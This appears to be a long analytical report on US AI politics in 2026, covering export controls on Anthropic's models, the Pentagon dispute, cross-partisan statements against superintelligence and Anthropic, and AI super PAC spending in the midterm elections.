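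A second conflict began on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a US company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the safeguards. Doing so could expose the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described only a narrow method, which turned up minor flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's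 GPT-5.5, could also find. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set by law.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology before this order, and for years it had advised companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

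None of this repeated the language used in February, and OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the U.S. government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. On June 26, OpenAI complied, and the Commerce Department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again.

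Anthropic received a binding order and had to withdraw models that people were already using, while OpenAI described its own delay as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). But the interruptions were similar in length. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls 18 days after imposing them. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended after about 12 days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission. OpenAI's president had given generously to a pro-Trump super PAC, but this did not exempt the company. Semafor described both cases as part of the administration's broader shift from a hands-off approach to intervention.

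### How matters stand

A week after the export order, and after meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he no longer considered it a national security threat (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). By September 2, Lutnick was calling Anthropic "back on the right side." In *Lutnick*, Curi (2026) called this a remarkable turnaround. Trump and Amodei had a private dinner that month, but Trump still rejected Amodei's calls for safeguards on the industry (CBS News, *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

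Lin's ruling struck down the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. But the D.C. Circuit left in place the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law, so the company can still lose defense work covered by that law. The courts also disagree about whether the Pentagon violated the Constitution. On October 13 Anthropic petitioned all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the petition, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

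### Four explanations for the dispute

Commentators have blamed ideology, the contract, competition between AI companies and Anthropic's support for regulation. Each would lead one to expect something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Officials stay hostile while the company's politics stay the same, and treat similar companies the same way | Trump and Lutnick made peace within months; Google and OpenAI, whose staff also lean left, kept working with the Pentagon |
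| Contract dispute | The Pentagon changes suppliers and goes no further | It changed suppliers, but officials also ordered civilian agencies and contractors to cut ties |
| Commercial rivalry | Competitors encourage the measures, benefit from them and escape similar ones | OpenAI signed a deal the same day, but faced limits on its own model in June |
| Lobbying for regulation | Attacks begin before the contract dispute and follow the company's support for state laws | Sacks attacked it over state laws in October 2025; the Pentagon's stated reasons were the contract and the press |

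Ideology best explains the administration's language, but it explains the timing of the dispute badly. A disagreement over contract terms does not require calling the other side "radical left", and Hegseth's references to effective altruism had no bearing on whether Claude was safe to use. But Anthropic's employees were giving mostly to Democrats both when the Pentagon praised the company in 2025 and when Trump reconciled with it in 2026. Republican voters rated the company about as highly as Democratic voters did.

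The contract was clearly the immediate cause. Hegseth's clause applied to every AI supplier, and he made his threats only after Anthropic refused it. But the contract dispute doesn't fully explain his response, because a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to make that easy. The wish to win a negotiation could explain some of the rest. Defense One (2026) noted soon after Hegseth's post that nobody knew whether the designation would become official or was a bargaining tactic. Michael's friendly email of March 4 and Hegseth's earlier threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude are both consistent with a bargaining tactic.

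The evidence for commercial rivalry is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI replaced Anthropic as a Pentagon supplier, but the Pentagon would have needed a replacement whatever the reason for the break. The US company that warned officials about Fable in June could have been a competitor, but it could also have been a customer or a security firm. Associations representing large technology companies supported Anthropic in court, which they probably would not have done if their members saw the ban mainly as an opportunity. The associations may have acted out of self-interest, since the government could ban any of their members next.

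Anthropic's lobbying explains the hostility before the contract dispute. Sacks's complaints were about state laws, and Amodei believed that Anthropic had lost goodwill by supporting regulation. Lobbying doesn't easily explain why relations improved while the company kept asking for safeguards, unless the administration had come to want some of them. By October 2026 the White House was itself telling frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

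The dates best fit a contract dispute that officials escalated after Anthropic argued its case in public. They used a political description of the company that Sacks had already given them. Officials may also have disliked Anthropic for ideological reasons, but there is little sign that Trump or Hegseth objected to Claude's politics, and the explanation doesn't depend on it. The culture-war language came almost entirely from the administration. In the negotiations Amodei wrote about reliability and the law, and even the angry leaked memo accused the Pentagon of lying and favoritism, not of having the wrong politics.

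## Critics of AI on the left and on the right

In October 2025, while David Sacks was attacking Anthropic for supporting state AI laws, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed a call for a far stricter measure than anything Anthropic had supported. Rice had been Barack Obama's national security adviser and later ran domestic policy for Joe Biden. Signing a statement with an opponent is much easier than writing a law with one, and Bannon's and Rice's political camps are each internally divided over AI.

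### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, organized the statement. The signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, an FLI press release (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In 2023, FLI asked for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley ignored, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

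Signers on the right included Bannon and the radio host Glenn Beck. Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Other signers included Prince Harry and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the total number of signers at more than 50,000.

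FLI chose which names to advertise, and an unlikely pair attracts more attention than two professors. The famous names show that FLI recruited in both camps, but not how the other signers vote. Signing also committed signers to little, since the statement names no law, agency or penalty. Most of the political figures FLI advertised had left office, so they would never have to vote on it.

The signers also did not need to share a reason. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* quotes the preamble, which lists dangers from "human economic obsolescence" to lost freedoms to extinction, so someone worried about factory jobs and someone worried about rogue machines could both sign.

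Semafor called the demand a ban, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions can be right, depending on the signer. A signer who expects researchers to make superintelligence safe within a few years is asking for a safety standard, while one who thinks nobody should ever build it is asking for a permanent ban. The two could campaign together until a company claimed to have met the conditions, and then disagree over whether it should go ahead.

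FLI's president, Max Tegmark, overstated public support when he said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll FLI released with the statement found that 5 percent supported the current unregulated development, but the other 95 percent may include people with no opinion. A more relevant figure is the 64 percent who wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

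Still, Bannon's signature is evidence against the fourth claim, that participants describe their opponents in culture-war terms. A populist who saw AI safety as a left-wing cause would be unlikely to sign alongside Rice.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

A year later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, gathered a more unusual group of signers for *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers write that Anthropic warns of the dangers of recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the CAIS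 newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups; Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos; and the philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of both men's movements. The environmental campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, as did Tim Estes, the chairman of Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative group. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, partly attributes this range to wording so vague that almost anyone could accept it.

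The charge that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" covers two opposite complaints. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that CAIS accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Verdon, by Dellinger's account, worries that Anthropic will use safety requirements to hold its competitors back. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, asks for roughly what Verdon fears when he urges Anthropic to seek binding laws that would make its competitors stop building self-improving AI too.

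The superintelligence statement at least contains a demand, whereas the signers of the Anthropic statement agree only on who is to blame. If CAIS had added a remedy, either Verdon or Aguirre would probably have refused to sign. Some signers may also have had a commercial interest. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, though he left it in August 2025.

Missing signatures are also hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who advocates openly published AI models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the wording too strong. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said that many safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed, though outsiders can't check his claim.

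### Investors and traditionalists on the right

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes two committed minorities and a large, loosely attached middle. The skeptics are mostly populists and religious conservatives, such as Senator Josh Hawley, but include more conventional Republicans such as the governors of Florida and Utah. They fear for jobs, children and local communities, and many draw on Christian social thought, including the pope's recent encyclical on AI. Bannon warns of "technofeudalism", in which rich technologists rule everyone else. The techno-optimists are fewer but have more money and better access to power. The best known are Marc Andreessen and Sacks, who has since left the White House post.

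The optimists' best argument is that delaying AI would also do harm. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because people will die whom AI could have saved. Those deaths would be as real as deaths caused by AI, though nobody could name the victims. Anyone who wants to delay AI therefore has to show that the delay would prevent more harm than it caused, not just that AI poses a risk.

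Many skeptics reply that the cures don't require superintelligence. Moore, the evangelical leader, wants AI tools that help cure diseases but no autonomous machines "that nobody knows how to control". This argument answers Andreessen only if companies can develop the tools without also building more general and more dangerous systems. If the same model designs drugs, writes software and improves its successor, it will be hard to write a law that distinguishes a tool from a superintelligence.

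The optimists' other main argument is the race with China. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* objects that this race, unlike the race to the moon, has no finish line, so the argument can justify unlimited spending. The people who make the argument also disagree about what it requires. Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang support selling advanced chips to Chinese customers. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, which are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose the sales because they see China as a threat.

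The alliance in the essay's title was an attempt to prevent this quarrel. Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed it in a February 2025 speech. She argued that technology could strengthen families by making it easier to work from home and giving every child a patient, knowledgeable tutor, and that investors and traditionalists had a common enemy in an overbearing state. According to The New Atlantis, the alliance had failed within a year. Traditionalists believe that limits, such as having one body, one family and one home town, give a life its meaning, while much of Silicon Valley treats limits as problems to solve.

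The essay argues that in practical politics the alliance broke down over what people who lose their jobs to AI should do instead. The author describes asking a prominent investor which small businesses AI would create, and the investor replied that it would create replacements for call centers. A single mother who loses a call center job needs work immediately. A basic income might arrive years too late, and it would not give her the purpose that traditionalists find in work. One conversation proves little about investors in general, but the question is fair, and Boyle's case for tutors and remote work doesn't answer it.

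The alliance between investors and traditionalists had another weakness. Both had agreed that government was the problem, but many traditionalists now want the government to keep chatbots away from children and slow the building of data centers.

Most elected Republicans belong to neither minority. The American Conservative describes them as pro-business, often uninformed about AI, and usually on the optimists' side. They make minor concessions, such as asking data centers to pay extra for electricity, but avoid the skeptics' stricter bills. The skeptics could win over many of these Republicans if enough voters became angry.

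### Whether the left takes AI seriously

Critics on the left often begin by questioning whether the technology works. In early 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer that left-wing intellectuals had dismissed AI as fake and so left the debate about its future to others. Many of them say that a chatbot only predicts the next word and so understands nothing. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues compared language models to parrots, which became the best-known image for this view. The Nation, The New Republic and N+1 have all published versions of this argument.

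Kagan-Kans answers that a simple mechanism can have large effects. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, yet it warms the planet. Predicting words across trillions of examples may likewise force a model to build a picture of the world, and companies now also train models to work through problems step by step. Bender makes the philosophical claim that text alone can't teach meaning, however good the models become. That may be true, but a model can take over someone's work without understanding it.

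Kagan-Kans also finds it odd to argue that AI can't do people's jobs but will put them out of work anyway. Both claims can be true, because employers may fire workers in the mistaken belief that AI can replace them. The stronger complaint is that people who expect a technology to fail have little reason to prepare laws in case it succeeds. In the fall of 2025, N+1 predicted that progress would stall, weeks before Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released much more capable models.

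Brian Merchant replies with political evidence in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local campaigns have stopped data centers, and the public supported the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to limit its use. Merchant credits much of this to left-wing and liberal arguments about labor, energy and the use of artists' work without consent, and suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the subject. Transformer isn't neutral here, since FLI gives money to its publisher, as its article *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses.

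Kagan-Kans and Merchant can both be right, because Kagan-Kans mostly discusses what left-wing writers believe about AI, while Merchant mostly discusses what left-wing campaigns have achieved. Merchant's examples show that the left holds popular positions, but they are weaker evidence that the left made those positions popular. Merchant grants that AI executives themselves frightened the public by promising to automate everyone's work.

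*The Critics are Right*, by Catherine Bracy, mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. This is notable because Bracy runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI policy in California. Bracy thinks the left has gained ground largely because the industry behaves so badly. Progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while Bannon and religious leaders talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work, the parts of life where most people encounter AI. Bracy adds that it hardly matters politically whether AI is as powerful as its makers claim, because it is already changing society. That is sound advice about hiring software but less helpful with superintelligence, since nobody would put political effort into prohibiting a machine they thought impossible.

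### Sanders and the data centers

Bernie Sanders, whom both Kagan-Kans and Bracy count as an exception, assumes that AI is powerful. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, calls it a "reasonable pause" to protect humanity. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, the ban would last until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and effective, redistribute its economic gains and keep it from raising utility bills. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

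The bill combines a safety advocate's goal with a populist's remedy, and the remedy doesn't suit the goal well. A ban on construction would limit how fast companies could grow, but they could keep training stronger models in their existing data centers. Transformer concluded that nobody had thought the bill through. Ocasio-Cortez also made a more conventionally left-wing case when she introduced the House version in June, citing surveillance by ICE and sexual deepfakes of women and children (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

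Labor unions have mixed interests. *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (Axios, 2026) reports that union leaders at the AFL-CIO's June convention demanded significant regulation of AI but also saw jobs for their members in building data centers. A construction ban would take work from those members now to protect other people's jobs later. *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, reports that Sanders has acknowledged the economic danger and blames technology companies for ignoring it.

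### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics advocates call talk of extinction a distraction, and they have long accused safety advocates of helping the industry, because warnings about all-powerful machines advertise its products. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on ordinary errors. People have already used Claude to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data.

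Torres (2026) goes further in *AI Safety, Explained* and accuses the safety movement of reactionary ideas, linking it to "TESCREAL", an acronym for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who popularized the term, trace these movements to eugenics. In their view, safety advocates and accelerationists share a project to replace or redesign humanity and disagree mainly about how carefully to proceed.

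Even if the history is right, it doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, because people with bad ideas can notice real risks. It is also weak evidence about party, since very few safety researchers call themselves conservative. The charge that safety advocates serve the industry has become harder to sustain, since they backed SB 1047 over the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and CAIS organized the attack on Anthropic. Yet during that attack Hendrycks complained that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured" the groups that should hold it to account, which is close to what ethics advocates have been saying for years.

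Opponents of regulation, by contrast, accuse safety advocates of left-wing politics. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that treat warnings about AI as a paid campaign for left-wing or "globalist" goals, and argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting them. Johnston signed the statement against Anthropic and is hardly neutral. But when critics call the same people eugenicists and globalists, the labels probably reflect the critics' own politics more than the bills those people support.

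### What the critics could support together

In March 2026, FLI tried to turn shared signatures into a program. Religious groups, unions, progressive organizations and conservative media figures met in New Orleans and approved a list of 33 principles (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). The AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Progressive Democrats of America endorsed the list, as did the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Bannon and Rice signed again. Bracy, who attended, had never met 97 percent of the participants and was struck by how closely they agreed.

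*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the superintelligence statement's prohibition but is much more specific. Its endorsers want powerful systems to have an off switch, and companies to label AI-generated content and test chatbots before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused a catastrophe. The endorsers also oppose bailouts for AI companies and legal personhood for AI systems.

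The omissions are as telling. None of the principles mentions discrimination by race or sex, labor unions or data centers.

| Subject | What the endorsers support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Prohibition until it is safe and the public accepts it | Who decides that, and who enforces the ban |
| Online speech | Freedom of speech; labels on AI content | Whether platforms should remove false or hateful posts |
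| Discrimination | No specific principle | Whether companies must check their systems for unequal results |
| Work | Broad sharing of AI's benefits | Union rights, higher taxes and a basic income |
| Government | Independent oversight and safety standards | Which government body would be in charge |

These disagreements are older than AI, and AI won't end them. For years Republicans accused technology companies of suppressing conservative speech and colluding with the Biden administration, so a rule on false posts would immediately divide the endorsers. Republican legislators in Idaho and Texas supported AI laws only after sponsors dropped the requirements to prove fairness, while Bracy's coalition includes civil rights groups.

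On work, the left would begin with unions and redistribution. The New Atlantis rejects a life of leisure on government transfers, and The American Conservative admits that the skeptics' ideas about labor are vague because the subject makes Republicans uncomfortable. The role of government may be the hardest problem. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who endorsed the principles, accuses both Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project". Someone who believes that will be wary of giving a federal agency power over AI.

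A lasting coalition depends on trades, in which each side votes for something it cares little about to get help with something it wants. The critics show little sign of making such trades yet. They have been most effective at blocking measures, as when populist Republicans and Democrats opposed the ban on state AI laws. They have also cooperated on narrow projects. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on a form for reporting harm from AI and on training for crisis counselors. In February, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make data centers supply their own power, so that households would not pay for it.

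Data centers may soon provide a harder test. In the second week of November, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to pass a moratorium before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Days later, leading House Democrats called for one too, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Hawley's bill with Blumenthal is about electricity costs, a problem that new power plants could solve. Sanders's ban would continue until Congress had also redistributed the gains from AI. The two sides might vote together to stop construction without agreeing on when it could resume.

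## AI money and data centers in the 2026 midterm elections

Investors, AI companies and their critics spent more on the congressional elections of November 3, 2026 than on any earlier election. The two largest networks of AI super PACs disagree about regulation, but each supported candidates of both parties. In close races, the Democrats they supported mostly won and the Republicans mostly lost, regardless of which network had supported them. Local votes on data centers went against the industry almost everywhere, including places that usually vote Republican.

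### Two networks with an arm in each party

The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state AI laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its largest donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. The network supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that each had received $10 million from Leading the Future.

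Public First, which wants binding rules for frontier developers, has the same structure, with one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network. When the company announced the first $20 million in February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has stipulated that its money cannot pay for election campaigns. That limit may matter less than it seems to, because the nonprofit could use Anthropic's money for other expenses and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

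Public First divided its money less evenly than Leading the Future. In the first months of 2026, its bipartisan committee sent $740,000 to the Democratic arm and $300,000 to the Republican one, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the conflict mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. The split among donors follows that rivalry more closely than it follows party, although OpenAI staff gave money to the other side. Meta funded its own committees in Texas and California instead of joining either network, and it and Google backed another committee for California's legislative races.

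Two smaller committees have a populist aim. AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors fund Guardrails Alliance. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. According to Gage, these committees want to make the AI industry's money a political liability and make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. They mainly attack candidates and seldom promote them.

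A few groups backed Republicans just as openly. Innovation Council Action, which had David Sacks's support, planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Alliance for a Better Future spent on Republican Senate candidates. One of its ads in Kansas praised AI but warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Gage counts the group among the tech right's allies, yet its chairman signed the statement against Anthropic two weeks after the election.

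### Party slogans in the ads

The committees rarely raised AI with voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while an ad in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". American Mission, Think Big's Republican counterpart, spent $747,550 supporting Gober.

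Fortune (2026) reported in March that the industry's ads in the Illinois Democratic primaries promised to fight the Trump administration and mentioned AI only occasionally. Leading the Future's main donors were therefore paying for ads that attacked a president they supported. The slogans are good evidence of what the committees thought primary voters wanted to hear, but they reveal little about what the donors believe.

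Even donors who see AI policy as partisan have reason to support both parties, because a federal AI law will probably need votes from both in the Senate and control of Congress changes often. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the AI committees were trying to spread a uniform message in both parties. The committees' donations show that they expect to find allies in each party, but don't show how many politicians already agree with them.

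### The Bores primary

The networks spent the most on the June 23 Democratic primary for a safe Manhattan seat. Alex Bores, the main author of the RAISE Act, was one of the candidates.

By March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million on ads against Bores, while supporters of stronger safeguards had spent about $602,000 to help him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. A poll by Public First Action put him at 20 percent, ahead of Micah Lasher at 19, Jack Schlossberg at 18 and George Conway at 13. Groups tend to publish polls that favor their own candidate, and a one-point lead means little in any poll.

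By Sataua's figures, Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. All outside groups spent over $40 million in total, so other groups must have contributed roughly $17 million. Sledge's analysis gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which means this one House race accounted for 42 percent of everything they spent on primaries.

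Bores finished second to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so the larger budget did not decide the race. The attack ads may still have worked, since he might have won without them. But if Leading the Future wanted to keep supporters of AI safety laws out of the seat, it gained little from his defeat.

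Its larger aim may have been to frighten other legislators. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, had done this in 2024 by helping to defeat candidates it considered hostile. Leicht's *Failing the Future*, published in April 2026 before the primary, argued that this method works only if everyone agrees on why the candidate lost. The attacks had raised Bores's profile and brought him donations, and a moderate legislator might conclude that fighting with accelerationists was an easy way to get attention and money. Leicht expected the effect of the spending to remain in dispute even if Bores lost, and it has. But a legislator who wants a safe career may notice only that Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, is not going to Congress.

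### Why the win rates mislead

Both networks did very well in the other primaries. Of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. All the candidates whom Public First supported had won except Bores.

Many of these candidates needed no help. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* cites Gober and another Texas Republican, Steinmann, on whom American Mission spent $511,025. Both won more than half the vote against several opponents and avoided runoffs. A committee that backs favorites can build goodwill with future members of Congress and advertise a high success rate, whether or not its spending changed any result.

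According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026), candidates backed by Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

Leading the Future became much more cautious after June. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The November results are therefore weak evidence of how much AI money could do in a close race.

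### The November results

Gage, using Transformer's tracker of FEC filings, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million for the whole election cycle. The safety and populist committees, which want more regulation, spent $44.4 million of it, and the tech right's committees spent $27.9 million. Sataua cites a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from White's tracker. The totals probably differ because the trackers count different committees.

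Both amounts are far below the total in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to groups connected with the industry. Some of those groups do not disclose their donors, and a group can save its money or spend it on lobbying.

The Higher Ground Institute, which published Gage's compilation, does not state a party affiliation in it. The institute appears to be a sister organization of Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for Democratic campaigns. Gage took the populist committees' record from Politico, Leading the Future's three defeats from TechCrunch, and some of the other results from Semafor. The race-by-race reports by Sataua and White, which draw on FEC filings, confirm most of the pattern.

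| Race | Spending by AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future network: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7 to 51.1 percent |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
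| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5 to 46.4 percent |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3 to 43.7 percent |

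Some details weaken Gage's summary that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election race it entered. The group's money for Buckhout went into her primary, which she won. Moskowitz won by only five points in a race that Sataua lists among the most competitive. Counts of the group's spending for Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, and part of it went to her primary runoff.

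The Florida race is the hardest to fit into a left–right account, because the network funded by Trump's technology donors supported the Democrat and the network built with Anthropic's money supported the Republican.

Democrats backed by Public First won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, where Scott Wiener took the San Francisco seat. Republicans it backed lost in Texas, Florida and Alabama, and only Ricketts won. The network had the same policy aims in both parties, so general public demand for AI safety rules would not by itself explain the difference.

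Every candidate the two populist committees targeted lost, six for Tomorrow Together and five for Guardrails Alliance. Both committees attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats involve ten people, nine Republicans and one Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California. White still listed Gomez's race and two others as too close to call on November 4, and Gage counted all three as defeats two days later.

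### Separating AI money from the national swing

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. They also gained a net 262 state legislative seats, according to an early count in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article in the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. In such a year, a committee that targeted Republicans in close races would have looked effective even if its ads had no effect.

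The ordinary party committees provide a baseline. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) measures the share of each group's general-election spending that supported the winner or opposed the loser. That share was 91 percent for HMP, a super PAC that works to elect House Democrats, and 100 percent for WinSenate, which supports Democrats for the Senate. For the main Republican committees for the House and Senate, it was 4 and 3 percent, respectively.

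If a committee had a 91 percent chance of being on the winning side in each of nine races, and the races were independent of one another, it would get all nine right about 43 percent of the time. This is a rough guide, because HMP's figure is a share of money, not of races. But a national swing affects many races at once, which makes a clean sweep likelier than the calculation suggests. The populist committees' record against Republicans is therefore close to what an average Democratic committee might have achieved. The swing against Republicans cannot explain Gomez's defeat, but that is a single race.

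Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost at the time were AI "boosters" on its scorecard of lawmakers' positions, and concludes that boosters were more likely to lose. Supporting that conclusion also requires the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 87 percent, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

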